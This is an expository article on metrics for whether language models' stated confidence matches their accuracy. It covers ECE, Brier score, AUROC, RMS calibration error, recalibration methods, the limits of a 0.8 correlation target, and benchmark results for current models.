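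If we replace the model's confidence with 60% on every answer, reliability and resolution are both zero, and the Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than the model's 0.25. Taken at face value, the model's numbers are less useful than a constant, because their overconfidence raises the Brier score more than their discrimination lowers it. The difference isn't conclusive, since its standard error is about 0.015 on 200 answers. The constant also has an advantage, because choosing 60% requires knowing the model's accuracy in advance. But a constant 50%, which requires no such knowledge, would score 0.25, the same as the model.

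### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The invented model has 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. It stated 90% confidence in 30 of the wrong answers, 70% in 24 and 50% in 26.

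- The correct answer has the higher confidence in 70 × (24 + 26) + 36 × 26 = 4,436 pairs.
- The two tie in 70 × 30 + 36 × 24 + 14 × 26 = 3,328 pairs.

Half the ties is 1,664, so

AUROC = (4,436 + 1,664)/9,600 ≈ 0.635

A user with time to check 40 answers would find 26 of the 80 errors by checking the 40 answers at 50% confidence, a modest improvement over the 16 or so they would find by picking 40 at random.

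More than a third of the pairs here are ties, which are common because models often state the same few round numbers. The definition in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense gives no credit for ties. Taken literally, it would give this model a score of 0.46, which looks worse than random, and a model with constant confidence a score of 0.

### What each score misses

The next table shows what happens to the three scores when the same 200 answers carry different confidence numbers.

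| Confidence on the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.635 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 50% on everything | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9%, 7%, 5% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.635 |

ECE gives the constant 60% a perfect score, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that even a classifier that ignores its input can reach zero.

ECE can rank a model first for the wrong reason, as it did in a small test posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (2026) tested six models on estimating the sizes of bird genera, families and orders, with 54 items per model. GPT-4o had the best ECE. The author attributes this to luck, because its confidence hardly varied and happened to match its accuracy. With so few items, the ranking could easily change on a second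 run, and the author says the test is too small to separate the strongest models.

A low calibration error also does not show how often a model is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that is always wrong but has zero calibration error because it always states 0% confidence.

AUROC, by contrast, doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. Dividing them all by ten would leave AUROC at 0.635, even though the model would then give 9% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. A user who took those numbers literally would reject most of the model's correct answers.

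Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score, so you can't tell from the score alone which is present. The invented model has some discrimination but bad calibration. Stating 50% confidence every time gives no discrimination and somewhat better calibration, yet both get a Brier score of 0.25. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score.

Accuracy affects both ECE and the Brier score, which also makes it harder to compare models. If two models say 100% every time, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, even though their stated confidence is identical. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in practice in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's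 (a correlation of −0.67).

One proposal is to compare models at equal accuracy, which can be done in two ways. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of them. The second reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker one's. After these adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

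These reversals don't show that the original ranking was wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if its answers are reweighted to 60% accuracy, it appears 30 points overconfident. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time and always states 80% confidence is 20 points overconfident, yet it would rank as better calibrated after the adjustment. Yang and colleagues' method is useful for comparing the confidence two models place in the same mix of right and wrong answers. The unadjusted figure is needed to judge whether a model's 90% can be trusted on a given set of questions.

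All these scores also treat each answer separately, so they can't detect confidence numbers that contradict one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested for such contradictions with two-step questions, where a model needs the answer to the first step before it can answer the second. A model given the first answer should be at least as confident about the second step as it was about the whole problem.

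Matta and colleagues used agreement among 16 answers as a measure of the model's confidence. On a separate set of factual questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.60 or less for the two other signals they compared, and it was also the best calibrated. On 31% of the two-step questions, it was higher for the whole problem than for the second step alone. Stated confidence was higher for the whole problem on only about 5%, mainly because it was almost always close to 100%. They acknowledge that the 31% might reflect contradictory beliefs, or that agreement might be a poor measure of what the model believes.

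### The calibration error used with Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reported a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error in place of ECE:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

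Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error differs from ECE only in that it squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root afterward. For the invented model, the average squared gap is the reliability term from the Brier score, 0.0275, so the RMS error is about 0.166, or 17%. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE.

RMS error squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It answered 97% correctly and its stated confidence averaged 84%, a difference of 13 points, but its RMS error was 24%. When they asked the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer, the confidence scores below 50% disappeared and the error fell to 9%, so a minority of very low scores had apparently caused much of the original error.

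In early results on Humanity's Last Exam, eight models had calibration errors between 73% and 89%. Their accuracy was between 3% and 13%, and on a test that hard, calibration error mostly reflects how high a model's confidence is overall.

Han and colleagues checked for this by replacing each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. The earlier model o1 had an error of 83% with its own numbers and 45% with random ones. For o3, the figures were 34% and 36%, which was not a significant improvement over random. Its reliability diagram also showed no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. o3's error was lower than o1's mainly because o3 spread its confidence over the whole scale.

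An easy test can be just as misleading, because it can make an overconfident model look well calibrated. On GSM8K, o1's stated confidence was 100% on almost every question and about 96% of its answers were right, so its calibration error was only 4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, where its stated confidence was also very high, the error was 83%.

Results reported under the same name may also use different bins. Matta and colleagues divide the confidence scale into 20 equal parts. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the code released with Humanity's Last Exam and sets the bin size to 40. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and splits them into groups of 50, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, uses groups of 100.

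Using bins with equal numbers of answers is a problem when many answers have the same confidence, because tied answers have to be split arbitrarily. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 60% on all 200 answers, and 120 are right. With equal-width bins, all the answers fall into one bin and the calibration error is zero. With bins of 50 answers, accuracy might be 66% in one bin and 54% in another by chance, and the error would typically be around 6%. That is small compared with the errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but enough to rank two well-calibrated models in the wrong order.

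### Rescaling on held-out answers

The invented model's calibration is easy to repair. Replacing its stated 90% with 70%, its 70% with 60% and its 50% with 35% lowers ECE from 0.16 to zero. It also lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2225, a drop equal to the reliability term, so the model now scores better than a constant 60% forecast.

AUROC stays at 0.635 because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, and a strictly increasing map preserves that ranking. Such a map can therefore correct calibration completely, but the 40 least confident answers will still contain the same 26 errors.

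The replacement values should come from held-out data, meaning a different set of graded answers. Choosing them from the same 200 answers, as above, guarantees an ECE of zero but doesn't show that they will work on the next 200. The 35% figure comes from only 40 answers and could easily be 15 points off. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) set aside 2,000 graded examples for this step in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*.

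Guo and colleagues compared several ways to find the map:

- **Histogram binning** replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin, as in the example above.
- **Isotonic regression** does much the same but never lets a higher confidence map to a lower one.
- **Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.
- **Temperature scaling** divides the network's raw scores by a single number *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

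Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on one set of images, while histogram binning reached 2.7% and isotonic regression 5.0%. The most flexible method, with thousands of adjustable numbers, fitted the held-out data too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%. The simple methods performed more similarly on news articles, and most of them made calibration slightly worse on one document set that was already well calibrated.

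Some of these maps can change the ranking. Histogram binning can reverse two levels if the higher one happens to have lower accuracy in the held-out data, and isotonic regression can merge levels and create ties. Temperature scaling keeps the model's chosen answer to each question, but with three or more options it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose a model gives its options 64%, 18% and 18% on one question and 51%, 49% and 0% on another. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to add up to one. Confidence in the first answer then falls to about 49%, below the second, which stays near 51%. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC a little.

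Temperature scaling also needs the model's token probabilities. Xie and colleagues explain that if a company provides only text, researchers have to work with the output alone, for example by histogram binning. This is less of a problem for stated confidence, since the number to be corrected is already in the text.

How well any of these maps works depends on how closely later questions resemble the held-out ones. If a map lowers 90% to 70%, but the model's "90%" answers on a harder set are right only half the time, the adjusted confidence is still 20 points too high. A new prompt can have the same effect, as o3's change on GSM8K suggests.

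The map can even be wrong for every part of the set it came from. Suppose the 100 answers at 90% were half history, with 45 of 50 right, and half mathematics, with 25 of 50 right. Reading "90%" as 70% is correct for the two together, but 20 points too low for history and 20 points too high for mathematics. No map based on stated confidence alone can fix this, because the stated confidence is 90% in both subjects. The correction would have to use the subject as well, which could also improve AUROC by ranking the history answers above the mathematics ones.

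## What a correlation above 0.8 would require

Searches for the origin of the 0.8 target have found no published source. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Progress*, a page that tracks measures of AI safety, lists nine numerical targets, such as a lying rate below 5% under pressure. None of them concerns calibration, and the same goes for EA Crux Project's *Alignment Progress*, a nearly identical page. With no source there is no definition to consult, and "actual confidence" could sensibly mean any of four things:

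- whether each single answer is correct, 1 or 0
- the accuracy of groups of answers with similar confidence
- the share of attempts the model gets right when it tries the same question many times
- the model's intrinsic confidence, such as its agreement across repeated answers

Whether a model exceeds 0.8 can depend on whether the correlation is calculated over single answers or over groups of answers with the same stated confidence. In the 200 invented answers from the previous section, the model was right 70% of the time when it said 90%, 60% when it said 70%, and 35% when it said 50%. Its confidence has a correlation of about 0.26 with the correctness of single answers and about 0.97 with the accuracy of the three groups.

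### Correlation over single answers

The usual (Pearson) correlation between confidence *c* and outcome *z* is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

*r* = Cov(*c*, *z*) / (σ_c × σ_z)

The covariance is the average of *c* × *z* minus the product of the two averages. For the invented model, the average of *c* × *z* is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.476

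Average confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.60, which multiply to 0.456, so the covariance is 0.020. The standard deviations are 0.156 for confidence and 0.490 for the outcomes, and

*r* = 0.020 / (0.156 × 0.490) ≈ 0.26

With only 200 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.39.

The model's overconfidence explains very little of the low correlation. If we replace its stated confidence levels of 90%, 70% and 50% with the true accuracies, 70%, 60% and 35%, calibration becomes perfect but the correlation rises only to 0.27.

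There is a simple formula for how high a calibrated model can get. Call its confidence *p* and its accuracy *m*, which is also the average of *p*. Among answers given at confidence *p*, a share *p* is right, so the average of *p* × *z* equals the average of *p*². The covariance is therefore the average of *p*² minus *m*², which is the variance of *p*. The outcomes are all 0 or 1, so their variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Putting these into the definition gives

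*r* = Var(*p*) / √(Var(*p*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

and squaring both sides,

*r*² = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

For a calibrated model, the squared correlation between confidence and correctness equals the resolution term of the Brier score divided by the uncertainty term. This ratio is the share of the variation in which answers are right that confidence accounts for. At a correlation of 0.8, that share is 0.8² = 0.64, or 64%.

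To reach a correlation of 0.8, a calibrated model has to be 64 percentage points more confident, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong. For any confidence signal, the covariance with correctness equals *m*(1 − *m*) times this gap, and in a calibrated model the gap therefore equals *r*². The invented model averages 79% on its right answers and 71% on its wrong ones, a gap of 8 points.

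Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 10%. Its accuracy is 50%, and every confidence value lies 0.4 from the average, so the variance of its confidence is 0.16. Dividing by 0.25, the variance of correctness at 50% accuracy, gives an *r*² of 0.64, so the correlation is exactly 0.8. If its confidence is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12, *r*² is 1/3, and the correlation is 0.58. If it is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the variance falls to 1/48, accuracy is 75%, and the correlation is 0.33. The table adds two cases for a model that is right 90% of the time.

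| Confidence of a perfectly calibrated model | Accuracy | Item-level correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half its answers, 10% on the rest | 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Spread evenly from 50% to 100% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Spread evenly from 80% to 100% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 98% on nine answers in ten, 18% on the tenth | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

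All five models are perfectly calibrated, but three of them miss the target of a correlation above 0.8. The last row shows an accurate model that meets it. This model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. It gives low confidence to 100 answers, 82 of which are wrong, so only 18 errors remain among the other 900. A model that could identify its own errors this well would presumably correct some of them.

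### Limits on the item-level correlation

A model's lowest confidence limits its correlation. Suppose a calibrated model never goes below some confidence *L*. For a given accuracy, its confidence varies most when every answer sits at one end of the range, at either *L* or 100%. The variance is then (*m* − *L*)(1 − *m*), and dividing by *m*(1 − *m*) gives

*r*² ≤ 1 − *L*/*m*

Reaching a correlation of 0.8 requires *L* to be at most 0.36 × *m*. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has to offer some answers that it rates as probably wrong, with 32% confidence or less.

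On some tests, a calibrated model can't reach a correlation of 0.8. In a true-or-false test, a calibrated model that picks the likelier option always has at least 50% confidence in its choice. The formula then gives *r*² ≤ 1 − 0.5/*m*, which is below 0.5, so the correlation stays below 0.71 however accurate the model is. With four options, the lowest possible confidence is 25%, and a calibrated model can't reach 0.8 unless its accuracy is above 69%.

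Withholding doubtful answers also lowers a model's correlation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 50%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rises from 50% to 75%, which most users would want. The correlation over those answers falls from 0.58 to 0.33, because their confidence covers only half the original range.

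The opposite trick is to add questions that are very easy or nearly impossible. For example, a model could be given 500 simple sums and 500 chances to guess a hidden number from 1 to 100. If it states 99% confidence on every sum and 1% on every guess, and is right that often, its item-level correlation is 0.98. Its confidence distinguishes sums from guesses but is the same for every sum, so it doesn't help identify which sums the model got wrong. A correlation above 0.8 therefore means little unless the questions are specified, and two models' correlations are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

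A correlation of 1 is therefore usually the wrong standard. *Your AI Says 'I'm Fairly Confident.' The Correlation With Accuracy Is 0.09* (Reyes, 2026) describes an AI agent on the social network Moltbook that logged 200 of its own factual claims. The agent reported a correlation of 0.09 between its hedges and whether the claims held up, which Reyes treats as effectively noise. It also reported an error rate of 23% before it began checking its claims. If that rate applied to the 200 claims, a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidence was spread evenly from 54% to 100% would have had a correlation of about 0.32.

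So 0.09 should be compared with something like 0.3. It still looks low, since the 95% interval for 200 claims runs from about −0.05 to 0.23. But the evidence is weak, because Reyes could not verify the agent's figures and the article does not explain how phrases such as "I believe" were converted into the numbers a Pearson correlation requires.

### Correlation over groups of answers

For the bin-level correlation, the invented model supplies only three pairs of numbers: 90% and 70%, 70% and 60%, 50% and 35%. Average confidence over the three groups is 70% and average accuracy is 55%. Multiplying each group's two deviations and adding up gives

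0.20 × 0.15 + 0 × 0.05 + (−0.20) × (−0.20) = 0.07

The squared deviations add up to 0.08 for confidence and 0.065 for accuracy, so

*r* = 0.07 / √(0.08 × 0.065) ≈ 0.97

Weighting the groups by their size also gives 0.97.

Grouping removes most of the variation that confidence failed to explain. Single outcomes jump between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.490, while the three group accuracies have a weighted standard deviation of only 0.132. The covariance is 0.020 in both calculations, because confidence doesn't vary within a group. With weighted groups, each holding a single confidence value, the two correlations are related by

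item-level *r* = bin-level *r* × √(resolution/uncertainty)

which for the invented model is 0.97 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26. The bin-level correlation can't exceed 1, so no relabelling of these three groups could raise the item-level correlation above 0.27. The limit of 0.71 on true-or-false questions survives miscalibration for the same reason. A model can exceed it only if it is right less than half the time at some confidence level, and there it would do better to give the other answer.

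A model can have a high bin-level correlation and still be grossly overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 80%, 90% and 100% confidence to equal numbers of answers, and 40%, 50% and 60% of them, respectively, are correct. Accuracy rises by 10 points with each 10-point rise in confidence, so the bin-level correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by 40 points at every level. Its item-level correlation is only 0.16, and its Brier score is about 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

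Correlation across confidence levels also doesn't measure how steeply accuracy rises. If a model's stated confidence is 60%, 80% and 100% and its accuracy is 70%, 71% and 72%, the three points again lie on a straight line and the correlation is 1. Yet a user would learn almost nothing from whether the stated confidence was 60% or 100%. This weak relationship does show up in the item-level correlation, which is 0.02 if the three groups are the same size.

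A correlation above 0.8 is also easier to reach by chance when there are fewer bins. If confidence had no relation to accuracy and the bin accuracies differed only by chance, three bins of equal size would still give a correlation above 0.8 about one time in five. The rate falls to about one in twenty with five bins and about one in 400 with ten. A model that uses only a few round numbers produces only a few bins, so a high correlation for such a model is weak evidence unless the test is large. Using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, makes the requirement weaker still, because it is exactly 1 whenever accuracy rises with confidence from each bin to the next.

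### Correlation with success over repeated attempts

Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model may get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each question therefore has its own success rate, such as 70%, and a researcher can correlate stated confidence with that rate across questions instead of with single right-or-wrong outcomes.

Nobody observes the true success rate, though. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of attempts, and the error in the estimate lowers the correlation even for a perfect report. Suppose a model's confidence *p* on each question exactly equals its true success rate. Over *n* attempts, the share it gets right varies around *p* with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The observed shares therefore vary more than *p* does, and across many questions the correlation comes to

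*r*² = Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6. With ten attempts per question,

*r*² = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/60) = 5/6

and the correlation is about 0.91. With one attempt the formula gives back the item-level figure of 0.58. The next table shows what a perfect report would score on narrower ranges of success rates.

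| True success rates spread evenly over | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 15 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 47 |

The same model might pass with 100 attempts per question and fail with ten. One remedy is to divide the measured correlation by the highest value a perfect report could reach, as psychologists do when they correct for unreliable tests. In the top row with ten attempts, a measured 0.73 would then count as 0.8. The correction requires an estimate of how much the true success rates vary, and that estimate is uncertain.

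A more basic drawback is that the success rate is measured per question, so it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times which planet has the shortest day, and it answers Jupiter, which is correct, six times and Saturn four times. If it states 60% confidence every time, it matches its success rate exactly, but a user who gets "Saturn" sees the same number as a user who gets "Jupiter". A model that stated 90% with "Jupiter" and 20% with "Saturn" would be far more useful, even though its confidence would be 30 or 40 points away from the success rate each time.

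Correlation with the success rate would therefore give a perfect score to an estimator that used only each question's difficulty, like the one Xia and colleagues simulated.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a high correlation across questions between a model's capability and its intrinsic, rather than stated, confidence. Capability is the share of sampled answers that match the answer key. Intrinsic confidence is the share of sampled answers that agree with the greedy answer, which the model produces by always picking the most probable next token.

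Some of that correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. If only one answer counts as correct and the greedy answer is right, a sampled answer is correct exactly when it agrees with the greedy one, so the share of samples that agree equals the share that are correct. The two shares can differ only on questions where the greedy answer is wrong. If a model's greedy answers are right on 90% of the questions, the shares are identical on those 90%. Neither measure uses stated confidence, so even a correlation above 0.8 would not show that users can rely on the confidence a model states.

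### Correlation with intrinsic confidence

If "actual confidence" means intrinsic confidence, the target concerns faithfulness. This reading fits the phrase best, since "actual confidence" would be an odd name for correctness. It is also the only one of the four readings under which a model could meet the target while getting every answer wrong.

A correlation above 0.8 here says surprisingly little about correctness. Suppose stated confidence correlates at 0.8 with agreement across repeated answers, and agreement correlates at 0.5 with correctness. If stated confidence carries no other information about correctness, its own correlation with correctness is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. But the two given correlations alone allow anything from

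0.8 × 0.5 − √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ −0.12

to 0.92, the same sum with a plus sign. So a model could meet the target and still be slightly more confident when it is wrong.

Finite sampling also lowers this correlation. Suppose a researcher measures agreement over 20 repeats, and a model's stated agreement rates exactly match its true rates. If the true rates are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the correlation can reach 0.85. If they run only from 80% to 100%, it can reach no more than 0.66, so even this model would fall short of 0.8.

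The researcher also has to choose a measure of intrinsic confidence, because the measures disagree with one another. Stated confidence can correlate at 0.8 with both agreement and a probe's reading only if those two correlate with each other at 0.28 or more. If they correlate less than that, at least one of the two tests must fail, whatever the model states.

The correlation can also be high when there is a constant gap between stated and intrinsic confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 80%, 90% and 100% when its intrinsic confidence is 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is 1, but its faithfulness is 0.6 on the average-gap measure that Yona and colleagues use.

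### What the Brier score implies about correlation

Papers on calibration often report accuracy and a Brier score but no correlation. Readers can use those two figures to calculate a minimum for the item-level correlation.

Imagine drawing the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from stated confidence. By the definition of correlation, the average squared error that remains is (1 − *r*²) × *m*(1 − *m*). Taking stated confidence at face value amounts to using one particular straight line, the one that predicts 0.9 when the model says 90%. Its average squared error is the Brier score, and that can't be lower than the error of the best line:

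Brier ≥ (1 − *r*²) × *m*(1 − *m*)

Rearranging gives

*r*² ≥ 1 − Brier/(*m*(1 − *m*))

Weather forecasters call the right-hand side the Brier skill score. It compares a forecaster with someone who always states the overall accuracy. If a model is right 75% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.06, the skill score is 1 − 0.06/0.1875 = 0.68, and the correlation is at least 0.82. It can't be −0.82, because a negative correlation always makes the skill score negative. If the model is right 90% of the time, a Brier score of 0.032 or less guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. Always stating 90% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.09.

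The skill score equals *r*² for a perfectly calibrated model, but for a miscalibrated one it can be too far below *r*² to be a useful minimum. The invented model, for example, has a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.24, or about −0.04, while its *r*² is about 0.07.

A correlation of at least 0.8 does not guarantee a skill score of at least 0.64. The earlier model that gave 90% confidence whenever it was right and 80% whenever it was wrong has an item-level correlation of 1. If it is right half the time, its Brier score is 0.325, worse than a constant 50% would get. A skill score of at least 0.64 would therefore be a stricter target, because it would guarantee a correlation of at least 0.8 and also exclude the overconfident models that pass on correlation alone.

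### Whether correlation makes a good target

The best argument for a correlation target is that it separates what is easy to repair from what isn't. Adding 20 points to every confidence value leaves the correlation unchanged, and so does squeezing the values into a narrower range. Rescaling on held-out answers corrects both errors but can't add missing information. On this view a model with an item-level correlation of 0.8 and a constant bias is a better starting point than a calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2, and I-know-nothing answers, such as 60% every time, earn no credit. (Strictly, their correlation is undefined, because a constant has no variance to divide by.)

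Correlation is also simple, since most readers know the scale from −1 to 1 and the item-level version needs no bins. AUROC ignores bias too, but unlike correlation, it treats a drop in confidence from 99% to 98% the same as a drop from 99% to 10%.

The argument holds for someone who will recalibrate the numbers before using them. But a person who reads "90%" in a chat window will probably take it at face value, and a constant bias of 40 points would mislead her however high the correlation. Correlation is also a poor training reward because it does not penalize this kind of error. It would reward stated confidences of 90%, 70% and 50% no more than 50%, 40% and 30%, since the two sets correlate equally well with the outcomes. A proper scoring rule would give the better-calibrated set a higher reward. Longterm Wiki's *Epistemic Virtue Evals* summarizes a 2025 proposal by the Forethought Foundation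 for public tests of AI honesty and judgment, which would score calibration with rules such as the Brier score, across many subjects and degrees of ambiguity. The proposal sets no correlation target. It would also change the test methods from time to time, so that developers could not simply tune their models to them.

Anyone who reports a correlation should say which of the four comparisons it uses, on which questions, and with how many answers, bins or attempts. They should also report accuracy and average confidence. In the example with 80%, 90% and 100%, accuracy is 50% and average confidence is 90%, which makes the overconfidence obvious.

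Average confidence and accuracy aren't always enough, however. The model whose stated confidence was 60%, 80% or 100%, while its accuracy barely changed, has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 71%. These differ by only 9 points, but its expected calibration error is about 16 points. So the report also needs a calibration error or a reliability diagram, and preferably a Brier score. If the model could decline to answer, the report also needs the number of questions it declined.

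## How closely current models' confidence follows their accuracy

Most language models tested since 2025 state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the questions. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published one of the broadest recent comparisons, with a preregistered analysis plan. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked for an answer and a probability. On most multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option.

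The comparison covers the 6,298 questions that all 11 models answered in a readable form. It leaves out 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the plan had no rule for scoring them. On average, the models were 88% confident in the answer they favoured and right 79% of the time.

### The hard-easy effect

The gap averages nine points but varies widely between tests. The table gives stated confidence minus accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

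| Questions | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | −22 | −16 | −6 | −14 |
| SciQ (science questions) | −15 | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | −3 | +8 | +14 | +8 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | −15 | +26 | +1 | +50 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | +2 | +44 | +8 | +24 |

Whether Claude Sonnet 4 appears underconfident or overconfident depends on the test. It was underconfident by 16 points on reading passages but overconfident by 44 points on HaluEval, where about half the answers it had to judge were false.

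This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, while its confidence falls only from 85% to 75%. The model is then 10 points underconfident on the easy test and 25 points overconfident on the hard one.

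How hard a puzzle is depends on the model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the 86 logic puzzles and o3 solved 97%, so on the same set GPT-4o looked far too confident and o3 looked too cautious.

Sorting questions by whether a model got them right would produce some of this effect by chance, because a few unlucky misses make ordinary questions look hard. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set in advance. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability that the guess is that close.

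For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34% and the actual probability was about 10%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 81% and the actual probability was 92%. The range was clear from the question, but most models didn't adjust their confidence enough.

Michael and colleagues measured this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy when the questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the width of the range.

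Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case of a hard test. In April 2025, Han and colleagues compared results on it with results on the much easier mathematics problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy, Humanity's Last Exam | Confidence | Accuracy, GSM8K | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 96% | 100% |

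OpenAI's o3 was 35 percentage points overconfident on one test and 13 points underconfident on the other. o4-mini was 59 points overconfident on the hard test, with a calibration error of 57%, but only 2 points overconfident on GSM8K, with an error of 3%.

All four models were less confident on the harder test, so their confidence reflected difficulty to some extent, even though o3's was of little use within Humanity's Last Exam.

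### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, written for the test and kept private so that they would not end up in training data. The questions are of four kinds, with 50 of each: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of a specific word in a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100 that their answer was correct. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among four options.

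ffrench-Constant and colleagues report accuracy, the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), but no correlations. The last column applies the lower bound from the previous section, which gives the smallest item-level correlation consistent with a model's accuracy and Brier score.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.66 |
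| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | uninformative |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | uninformative |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | uninformative |
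| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.70 |

The bound is uninformative for three models because their Brier scores are worse than if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. Their correlations could still be positive. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, has the highest minimum correlation.

All of the minimum correlations are below 0.8, but the actual correlations could be higher. Given Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score, a correlation of 0.8 would require a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy of about 19 points, but its average gap (the ECE) is only 7 points. Both could be true if a few answers had very large gaps and the rest had almost none, but a correlation near 0.7 is much more likely.

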